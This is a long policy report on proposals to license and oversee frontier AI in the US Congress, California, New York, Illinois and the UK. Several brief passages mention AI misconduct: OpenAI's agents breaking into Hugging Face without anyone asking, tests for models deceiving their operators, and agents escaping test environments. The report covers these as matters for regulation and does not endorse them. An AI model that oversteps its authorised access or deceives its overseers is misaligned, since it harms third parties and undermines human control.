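In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law, and its first item was licensing by an independent oversight body. Companies developing sophisticated models, or models for high-risk situations, would have had to register with this body, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* adds that the body could have audited companies seeking a licence. The senators gave it a broader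 job than Altman had suggested, because it would have covered high-risk uses as well as powerful models.

The framework would also have let private citizens sue AI companies for breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. The companies could not have defended themselves with Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. The two senators had therefore combined the agency that several members wanted in May with the lawsuits that Hawley had offered as an alternative. This was a sensible response to Hawley's worry about regulatory capture, since victims could still have gone to court if the regulator did nothing.

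Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal called the framework a milestone and hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023. But the senators did not follow the framework with a bill to create the oversight body. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, describes the framework as proposed but not enacted.

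The proposal's breadth probably contributed to this, though that is an inference. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists its other four parts as legal accountability, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Combining them gave each group of opponents a reason to resist the whole package. A company that could accept a licence might still fight the loss of a legal defence, and one that sold no chips abroad might not care about export controls. Senators would also have had to divide the work between committees. Marsha Blackburn had said in May that, on privacy alone, the Commerce and Judiciary committees would both have to decide how to proceed.

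### A model bill from outside Congress

Advocacy groups could write more detailed plans than the senators because they did not need votes for them. In the spring of 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, released a complete draft law, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act*. The act would have required developers of advanced systems to get permits, and it would have let the government monitor AI hardware and use emergency powers. A new office, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would have run the system. The act would also have reformed civil liability, so that the office was not the only deterrent to carelessness.

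The Center for AI Policy matched its draft to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had contacted more than 45 government offices, non-profit organisations and AI laboratories. The center's *Release* presented the draft as an offer to work with others on legislation. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft.

A year later, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) kept the dedicated office, hardware monitoring and emergency powers from the group's first proposal, but based permits on audits by independent private bodies, so the office would have needed fewer experts of its own. This second version seems to have found no sponsor either, although private auditors became a common feature of the 2026 bills.

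### Romney's four options and one bill

In April 2024 the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King proposed a framework for what they called extreme risks, limited to AI that could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. In a joint letter (Reed 2024), they presented it as an addition to proposals on other AI risks, so they avoided most of the disputes that the Blumenthal–Hawley framework had prompted.

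The letter noted that companies already had to report their very large computing clusters to the government. An executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 required this, but a later president could cancel the order without Congress. The senators wanted a permanent framework. Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* says the oversight would have covered frontier AI "hardware, development, and deployment".

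AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* would have required developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. The only test would have been whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. On paper, an official could not have refused a licence because the model was biased or politically inconvenient.

The licences would have come in tiers. A company could have published a low-risk model for anyone to download, but might have had to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use. If a model gave useful help with pathogens once somebody removed its safeguards, the company could perhaps have sold supervised access to hospitals, but it could not have published the weights. Tiers would have been more flexible than a simple yes or no, but officials would have had to judge how well a safeguard would withstand attack.

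The senators left Congress to decide whether to create a new agency. KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* lists the options. Congress could choose the Commerce Department, through NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, or the Energy Department, because it houses the national laboratories. It could also create a new agency or a body to coordinate existing ones. Whichever it chose, the senators wanted the staff to include AI scientists and engineers, and specialists on loan from other parts of government.

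Leaving the choice open was probably good tactics, because the four senators could agree on the risks and the licence without first settling which department would gain power. It also shows that they thought the powers mattered more than a separate agency. Romney was still arguing for the framework in June, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024).

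By December, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King had chosen to propose an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department. They introduced the plan as the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act with Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* says that the office would have worked with industry to protect frontier models from misuse. The list of risks now included radiological weapons. The bill's title suggests that its sponsors expected the next Congress to be more receptive to arguments about national strength than to arguments about safety.

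The bill had only weeks to pass before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate the same day. The lack of time is enough to explain this bill's failure, but it doesn't explain why the senators took eight months to turn their framework into a bill, or show whether their colleagues would have supported it.

### Altman's changed position

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order that day, removing the legal basis for the reporting duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a sharp change in the political mood afterwards. The federal government feared that overregulation would slow AI development and actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier models. International meetings also gave less attention to safety and more to investment and national control of the technology.

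Altman testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025, at a Commerce Committee hearing. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much it would harm the United States in the race with China to follow Europe in creating a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be disastrous. Journalists reasonably treated this as a reversal, because two years earlier he had asked for an agency that could stop a company from releasing a model.

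The two statements can be partly reconciled. Cruz had described the system as heavy-handed, and few witnesses would endorse something described that way. Altman had also said in 2023 that licensing was for later, more powerful systems. But models had become much more capable by 2025, and he did not use the hearing to revive his proposal for a licensing agency or explain what a lighter version would look like, as a consistent advocate of licensing could have done.

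There are several plausible reasons for the change, and the public record doesn't show which was decisive. OpenAI had more to lose from a delay, because its products earned far more than in 2023 and it had closer competitors. The new administration was hostile to the idea, and Altman may also have become more worried about Chinese competition, a danger he had raised at the first hearing. Supporters of a licensing agency could no longer point to OpenAI's chief executive as an ally, but some carried on, including ControlAI, which was promoting its plan for a licensing regulator in the same month.

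### Testing first, with a regulator to follow

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department would then use the results to recommend a permanent system of oversight. Critics had long complained that Congress was being asked to regulate before anyone had good evidence, but this bill would make officials collect the evidence first.

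Participation in the programme would be compulsory. The developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, would come under the law as soon as it took steps to start the training run in January. The department could then demand Heron's code, training data and weights. Its testers would try to defeat the model's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers, look for signs that it deceived its operators, and give the developer a formal report on the risks they found.

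The company could still release Heron in September even if the report was alarming. The bill prohibits a release only if the developer has failed to take part in the programme or hand over what the department requested. In this respect the bill is much weaker than the licensing plans of 2023 and 2024, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* rightly contrasts it with companies' earlier voluntary commitments.

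In practice, the difference from a licence might be smaller. The bill sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't define what taking part involves. A cautious department could tell a developer that it had not fully participated until the tests were finished, and the developer would have to wait or risk a fine of at least $1 million a day. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the arrangement a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one. Calo's critics made a similar prediction in 2014, but this one is better founded because the bill requires the department to plan for regulation.

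That plan would be due within 360 days of the bill becoming law, with updates at least yearly. The Energy Secretary would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware. The plan would also have to suggest any changes the government needed to run a permanent system, such as a new office in an existing agency, a new agency or more money. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would have to develop options for managing it, including nationalisation. Superintelligence here means AI that could match or exceed people at most tasks and escape their control. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

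The sponsors let only Congress extend the law. The secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if a resolution approving it passed Congress and became law. This protects companies from an agency that keeps widening its own authority, but it gives up speed, the main advantage of rulemaking.

The Energy Department was a reasonable place to run classified tests because its laboratories already do secret work on nuclear weapons, and the senators behind the 2024 framework had listed it as an option. Testing there would also avoid the Commerce Department's conflict of interest. But Chemical Facility Security News notes that the bill provides no new funding. The department would have to take staff and computing power from its other work, and Blumenthal had warned in 2023 that an agency given too few resources would fail.

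The programme might have been useful before the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI's internal model had exceeded the threshold, officials could have demanded information about it even though it was unreleased. But they would have had to know what to ask for, because the bill does not require developers to report incidents unprompted. The bill also defines loss of control very broadly, to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. That could describe a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. Testers would need a narrower working definition to separate dangerous behaviour from ordinary mistakes.

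In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley justified the bill by saying that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported". FedScoop contrasted the bill with Trump's move away from Biden's emphasis on safety. A Republican sponsor could make the bill harder to dismiss as a return to Biden's policy, but Hawley could not decide whether it got a hearing.

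The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day the two men introduced it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no later action as of June 2026. Cruz, who chairs the committee, had introduced a bill that September to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. His preference for lighter regulation is the most likely reason for the delay, though this too is an inference. The proposals of 2023 and 2024 have lapsed, and this bill will too unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

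## Why did California drop its Frontier Model Division, and what did states set up instead?

In February 2024, while members of Congress were still publishing outlines, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have created a small regulatory office called the Frontier Model Division. He removed the Division in August to win over critics, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. California has since enacted a weaker law without a regulator. New York has placed an office inside its financial regulator, and Illinois relies partly on private auditors.

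### The Division in its first form

As introduced on 7 February 2024, *SB 1047* would have placed the Division in California's Department of Technology, which approves and oversees the state's own computer projects. The Division would have reviewed developers' yearly compliance certificates, issued safety guidance, accredited private checkers for three years at a time and published anonymized incident reports. It would also have told the attorney general about possible violations, advised on which AI accidents might justify a state of emergency, and drafted jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model.

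Suppose this version had applied to the company behind Heron, the imaginary model from earlier. Before starting to train Heron in January, the company would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that Heron would have a hazardous capability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of a slightly later draft, lists these capabilities, which include helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

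If the company could rule them out, it would escape most of the bill's duties. Otherwise it would have to write a safety protocol, build a way to shut Heron down, and not train the model at all if an unreasonable risk of a critical harm remained. The company would make these judgements itself. If tests after training reassured it, it could send the Division its reasons as late as 30 days after Heron went on sale, and the Division could not block the release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), was therefore right that the bill did not create a licensing system.

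Some developers had to follow the Division's guidance. A developer that couldn't make the safety determination needed a protocol that met the criteria in that guidance. By March the bill required these developers to implement all "covered guidance", which included industry best practices as well as the Division's advice.

The Division could also have affected lawsuits. A developer could not rely on a safety determination that ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk, and any risk the Division had already identified counted as foreseeable. For example, if the Division had warned about a way to remove a model's safeguards, a company that ignored the warning would have had a hard time defending its determination in court.

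Fees from a few developers would have paid for the Division, but it could have spent the money only after the Legislature appropriated it.

CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected in April that the new body had "an ambiguous and ambitious purview". It also complained, fairly, that the bill required developers to report "unsafe" behaviour by a model without defining the word. By July the definition of a reportable incident no longer used the word and covered only events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

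### A board above the Division

In June the Assembly committee moved the Division into the Government Operations Agency, the Department of Technology's parent body, and placed it under a new Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed three of the Board's five members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other two. No seat was reserved for an expert on weapons or AI safety.

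The Division also gained its first real rulemaking power. The 3 July draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required it to issue regulations, by January 2027 and every year after that, updating the compute thresholds that decided which models the law covered. The first threshold was 10^26 operations.

But the bill also covered a newly trained model only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million, and only the Legislature could change that figure, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. If a developer had trained a dangerous model for $40 million, the bill would not have covered it, however low the Division set the compute threshold.

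The Division gained this power but lost some control over auditors. The committee's June version would have required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division. The July draft only required developers to hire an auditor each year, and had the Division publish advice on good auditing.

### What the August amendments changed

Wiener's amendments of 15 August removed the Division from the bill and gave three of its duties to the Government Operations Agency: updating the thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. They kept the Board but expanded it from five members to nine. The table compares the bill's three main versions, all of which made the attorney general responsible for suing developers.

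| Version | Body | Main duties | Funding | Binding powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Division in the Department of Technology | Review certificates, issue guidance, accredit checkers, publish incident reports, advise the attorney general | Developers' fees, once appropriated | No regulations, but some safety protocols had to meet its guidance |
| July 2024 | Division in the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board | Much the same, with advice on audits instead of accreditation | Developers' fees, once appropriated | Yearly regulations on compute thresholds |
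| August 2024 | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board | Update thresholds, issue guidance, regulate audits | No fees or dedicated fund | Yearly regulations on thresholds and audits, subject to the Board's approval |

The amendments made the bill stricter in one respect. The Division could only have advised auditors, whereas the agency's rules would have bound them. The final text, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August, also moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026. But the agency had until January 2027 to write the rules, so auditors could have worked for a year without them.

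The Board also became more powerful, since none of the agency's regulations or guidance could take effect without its approval. Its new seats were for experts on weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, among others. Members could not take instructions from anyone or have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated, so the member representing the AI industry would presumably have had to give up any shares in a covered developer. Whoever appointed a member could also dismiss that member at any time, so a governor who disliked the Board's decisions could have replaced five of the nine members.

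Cutting the Division from the bill removed most of the state's planned capacity to use what developers reported. Compliance statements and incident reports would instead have gone to the attorney general, who would have had no Division to review them and point out possible violations. As a substitute, the amendments would have required developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with some redactions, so that researchers and journalists could look for problems. Outsiders who noticed a vague promise in a protocol could not have demanded the test results behind it.

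Guidance also lost most of its force. The spring version of the bill would have required some developers to implement it, but now developers only had to "consider" it, along with industry practice and advice from federal bodies.

### The reasons on record

Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the Division was removed because people "worried about excessive institutional overhead", and that its three most important responsibilities survived. When Wiener announced the amendments, he said instead that the attorney general's office had always had the power to enforce the bill, so the change simplified the structure without much weakening the state's power over bad actors. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the amendments were meant to make the bill more acceptable to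 Silicon Valley.

Wiener was right that the Division could not have fined a company or taken one to court, but he left out its role as the attorney general's technical adviser. Enforcement would probably have suffered without that advice, because a lawyer reviewing a 200-page safety protocol needs somebody to explain whether its tests are meaningful.

The same amendments limited enforcement more directly. The July draft allowed civil penalties against developers who broke the rules even if nothing had gone wrong, while the August version allowed them only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. This change may have made the Division seem more dispensable, because an attorney general who can seek penalties only in those cases has less use for an office that looks for early signs of trouble.

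The complaint about overhead is harder to judge because legislators had little idea what the Division would cost. The Assembly committee's June analysis noted that the bill had a fiscal effect but gave no figure. If the Division had cost $10 million a year and five developers had split that equally, each would have paid $2 million, or 2 percent of the computing cost of the cheapest model the bill covered. Companies may have worried more about the paperwork than the fee. The timing suggests that cost mattered, since the amendments came as the bill went through the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills will cost the state. But the final version still required officials to write three sets of rules and guidance every year, and no longer included fees to fund that work.

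A lack of expertise was probably a more serious problem than a lack of money. Neither the Department of Technology nor its parent agency had an obvious supply of people who could judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The August amendments put experts on the Board but abolished the office that could have employed scientists and engineers to support them.

Wiener gave up the Division and its staff, but people still saw the bill as creating a regulator. Nearly a year later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) still described the Board as "a new state agency".

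### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 41 votes to 9, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he mentioned the Board when summarising the bill but did not list it among his objections.

He mainly objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

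An agency with broad powers to update the law could have met part of this objection, but SB 1047 set the $100 million minimum in statute, so its agency could not change it. In June, the Assembly committee had presented that minimum as a reassurance to start-ups that no official could extend the law to them. Newsom was therefore criticising a limit on the regulator's discretion that was meant to calm the bill's opponents.

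The veto message can't prove that the Board played no part in the governor's decision, because he may have had reasons he didn't publish, and industry groups had opposed the bill for months. The veto does show that removing the Division was not enough to save the bill.

### SB 53 and its missing regulator

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report on frontier AI policy in June 2025. Wiener used their recommendations to write a narrower bill, SB 53. According to the 2025 Assembly analysis, the bill set no standard for developers' safety plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they dealt with catastrophic risks.

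The July 2025 draft still gave the attorney general two of a regulator's functions, receiving incident reports and updating the definition of a large developer by regulation. The Assembly committee also wanted outside audits every year, starting in 2030, which it thought would give a young auditing industry time to grow. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that legislators had removed both the audits and the rulemaking power by September. This was the second year in a row that a frontier AI bill lost much of its supervision late in its passage through the Assembly. In place of the rulemaking power, the Department of Technology would recommend changes in the law's scope to the Legislature.

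According to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill was the first in the United States to require transparency about the safety plans of the most advanced models. Newsom signed it that September. Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the attorney general brings cases, and the Department of Technology advises on the law's scope. If a developer publishes a weak safety plan and follows it, none of the three is responsible for telling it to improve the plan.

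The penalties are also lower, at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training the model for a first violation that caused harm, and up to 30 percent for a later one. For any newly trained model the bill covered, the 10 percent cap would have been at least $10 million.

The two bills also defined incidents differently, which mattered after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. State officials decided that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's "behavior other than at the request of a user" demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no damage occurred. Its definition made no exception for evaluations.

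The breach fits those words better, since nobody at OpenAI had asked the models to attack another company. OpenAI could still have argued that the episode did not increase the risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage. The Division could not have settled that argument with a regulation, because it could make rules only about the thresholds. The regulator that advocates say could have repaired California's definition would have needed more power than the Division that California nearly created.

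### New York's office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025 without creating an office to run it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought most of the text closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the amended act also creates an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services.

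The office will receive developers' reports, assess the largest companies and publish its findings every year. It can also write rules and charge developers for its costs. On paper, these powers make it stronger than California's Division was. A developer will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents.

Although it is a financial regulator, the department has relevant experience. It supervises banks and insurers, sends examiners into them, and has enforced detailed cybersecurity rules since 2017. It knows how to demand records from a large company and collect its costs from an industry. It also has no duty to promote AI companies, so it avoids the conflict that a regulator in the federal Commerce Department would face. But bank examiners have no special knowledge of AI models, and a superintendent dealing with a failing insurer may not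 have much time for a small AI office.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 the office existed mainly as a set of statutory powers, and nobody could yet judge how it would use them. If its first rules only specify the format of reports, the office will mainly collect them, but rules on how developers must test their models would make it a real regulator. Congress could also override the law before the office has done much.

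### The theory of regulatory markets

Illinois and California have looked to private organisations for some of this supervision. The theory behind the idea, the "regulatory markets" that Hadfield and Clark proposed in 2023, has a more ambitious aim than saving the state money. It divides the work between the state and a new kind of business.

The government sets a target, such as a maximum acceptable rate of a given kind of failure. It then licenses private companies to act as regulators and requires every AI developer to buy oversight from one of them. The private regulators write the detailed rules and compete to meet the target more cheaply or reliably. The government checks their results and can withdraw the licence of any that fall short.

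Suppose the target is that no agent should reach the open internet from a test environment. One private regulator might require developers to disconnect their test computers completely, at a cost of $5 million a year. Another might allow a limited, constantly monitored connection, at a cost of $2 million a year. If both methods work, developers will choose the second and save $3 million a year, and no official has to know in advance which was better. If agents keep escaping under the second method, the government withdraws that regulator's licence.

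Unlike an auditor, a private regulator in this scheme writes the rules, so it can respond to a new danger without waiting for an agency or a legislature.

Companies would pay the private regulators that check them, so those regulators would have the same reason to be lenient as auditors do. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing the licence to prevent this. For example, a private regulator with five clients that each pay $10 million a year might attract a sixth by relaxing its standards. Its income would rise from $50 million to $60 million, but it would lose everything if the government found out. Over a single year, leniency would be profitable on average if the chance of being caught were less than one in six.

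The government could easily meet that standard for common failures, because it would see them in the results. It would struggle with catastrophes, which are the main reason for regulating frontier models. If a careful regulator kept each client's yearly chance of a disaster at one in a thousand, and a careless one let it rise to one in a hundred, the careless regulator would still have about an 86 percent chance of a clean record with five clients over three years. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods rather than wait for results, and it would need the experts whose scarcity was a reason for using private regulators.

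Regulatory markets therefore seem better suited to problems that leave plenty of evidence, such as escapes from test environments or successful attacks on a model's safeguards. These problems may also be warning signs of larger failures, although nobody has shown how reliably they predict a catastrophe. A state using this system would still need its own technical office, but that office could be smaller than a full regulator.

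### Auditors in Illinois and California

No state has adopted the full scheme. Illinois's SB 315 adopts only the private checking, requiring outside audits of large AI developers every year. The developer still designs its own safety plan, and an audit may not reveal that the plan was inadequate. A yearly audit can also come after a model's release. If an auditor visits every January, a company could first use a model internally in February and release it to the public in the autumn before anyone from outside checks how the company handled it.

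SB 1047 had gone further in controlling auditors. Its final version called for yearly regulations on their independence and competence, and let the attorney general seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. Penalties for related violations could have totaled up to $10 million. The threat of penalties might have discouraged auditors from favoring their clients, but only if someone checked their work, and the bill assigned nobody to repeat an audit.

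AB 1405 is one of two later California bills that address different parts of the problem. In its 2025 form, it would require AI auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency before doing certain audits, and would let members of the public report misconduct. The state could then see who is working as an auditor, but enrolment alone would not show that an auditor can assess a frontier model.

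SB 813 comes closer to a regulatory market. Senator Jerry McNerney's *CA Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* describes the version that the Senate passed by 31 votes to 7. Independent panels of experts, academics and government officials would write safety standards. Once a new California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission had approved the panels, they would certify and monitor developers. Like Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, the panels would both write rules and check compliance. The bill then went to the Assembly, where SB 1047 had lost its Frontier Model Division.

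The bill, the Voluntary AI Standards Act, does not require developers to join the scheme, so they need a reason to do so. McNerney's original 2025 draft gave them a real incentive by offering certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. But if a panel carelessly approved a dangerous model, that defence could also make it harder for the victims to sue. Without such a benefit, the companies most likely to volunteer are those that are already careful. Hadfield and Clark avoid this problem by requiring every developer to buy oversight.

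### A commission by ballot

Campaigners in California have also tried to bypass the Legislature with a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the commission would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid for by fees, assessments and penalties. The committee's June analysis had given no comparable estimate for the Division.

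The funding was planned more carefully than SB 1047's. The Legislative Analyst's Office describes a California AI Safety Fund with registration fees based on a company's revenue in the state, followed by annual assessments of up to 0.5 percent of that revenue. Some companies would instead pay according to their research spending in California, so the fund would also collect from a laboratory that spends heavily but sells little. If the first fees were too low to set up the commission, the state could lend it up to $10 million, repayable with interest within three years of the first assessments. At the maximum rate, covered companies with a combined $8 billion in Californian revenue would pay $40 million a year.

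The Analyst's Office warned that the state's tax revenue could fall if companies changed their research or investment plans in response, but it was uncertain whether they would. A developer that moved its laboratory to Texas and kept its Californian customers would still owe assessments based on sales. But the commission would find it harder to inspect that laboratory, and a state regulator that wants to see models before release needs access to the places where companies build them.

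## What happened to similar proposals in other countries?

Britain, Canada and the European Union have all considered new bodies to oversee AI. Only the European Union has created one with binding powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Canada's bill died in committee. British governments of both main parties have kept relying on existing regulators, although two parliamentary committees asked for a new one in the autumn of 2026.

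### Britain's preference for existing regulators

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields. Professional Security's *MPs on AI* lists them as safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the government chose this approach because it was flexible and would encourage innovation. The white paper also argued that a new regulator for all sectors would cause confusion and would conflict with the work of Britain's existing expert bodies. This argument is weakest for general-purpose models, as in the American debate.

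The UK government did not rule out legislation. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes its conditions. Ministers would have to find that existing safeguards were inadequate, that companies could not be relied on to carry out voluntary measures, and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. They would also need to have identified a targeted remedy. These conditions were hard to meet because officials with no right to inspect a model would struggle to show that a developer's voluntary measures were failing. As a partial answer, a committee of MPs suggested in 2024 naming any developer that refused to let the government's testers see its models.

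In November 2023, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill as an alternative. It was a private member's bill, which is one proposed by a legislator outside the government, and such bills seldom become law without ministers' support. It would have created an AI Authority to check that existing regulators were taking account of AI, look for gaps between them and accredit independent auditors. The Authority would mainly have coordinated other regulators, making it closer to Calo's robotics commission than to a licensing agency.

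The House of Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but Parliament dissolved for a general election before the House of Commons considered it. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26 Alert Sample* lists it under a parliamentary session that has since ended, and private members' bills lapse when their session ends. In February 2026, Holmes was still calling for a law covering the whole economy and rejecting what he called a "wait and see" approach (Holmes 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*).

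### Labour's delayed bill

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That promise was much closer to frontier regulation than Holmes's bill. In a reply to the Commons science committee, the new government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on it shortly, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also promised a statutory basis for the AI Security Institute, which had been testing models with companies' consent since 2023.

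The promised consultation did not follow. In October 2025 a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it was rumoured to have slipped into the next year, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The witness also complained about the bill's expected scope, which the government had described as "tomorrow's models, not today's". A law limited to future models would have been easier for companies to accept, but it would not have covered the systems people were already using.

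Advocates disagreed about what the institute should become. ControlAI proposed building a British regulator from the institute and keeping it inside the science department, although its American plan would take CAISI out of the Commerce Department. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* recommended making the institute independent but giving it no regulatory role. There is a reasonable case for separating testing from regulation, because a developer may be less open with a tester that can also fine it. But if the testers have neither legal powers nor a regulator to report to, a developer can stop cooperating.

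The government's statements have not settled what caused the delay. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that static forms of regulation might not suit AI. In October 2026, Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. A shortage of votes is an unlikely explanation, because Labour had won a large majority.

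### Two committees ask for a regulator

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee had found that many regulators dealt with some harms from AI, but nobody coordinated them. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI.

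The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, rather than catastrophic risk. The regulator it proposed would therefore cover AI in every sector. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the regulator would set codes of practice and transparency requirements and impose sanctions. Some high-risk systems might need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The proposals also cover frontier AI. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the development of very powerful systems, such as superintelligence, among the proposed prohibitions.

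The plan's main weakness is its breadth. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that one body might lack the specialist knowledge to judge AI in both hospitals and law firms, and might apply the same rules to both. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, had also told the committee that it did not consider AI's privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation". The office has an interest in keeping its responsibilities, but it also knows its powers well. Both objections are weaker against a regulator limited to frontier models.

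The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed something closer to that in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the AI Security Institute but points out that it "is not a regulator". The committee says voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

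Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the committee's solution. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the resulting rules. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, block a release or suspend a service already on sale. In the earlier hypothetical example of Heron, officials could intervene during the January training run and the June staff trials as well as at the September release. Separating testing from enforcement also addresses the concern about turning the institute into a regulator, but both bodies would have to hire from the same small group of experts.

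### The government's reply

The government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November 2026 and stressed that existing specialist regulators would keep their role, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislated further, but he gave no timetable.

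Burnham acknowledged the danger. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces his evidence, in which he read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had just sent him. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham proposed four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November of that year. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the institute will publish proposed international standards.

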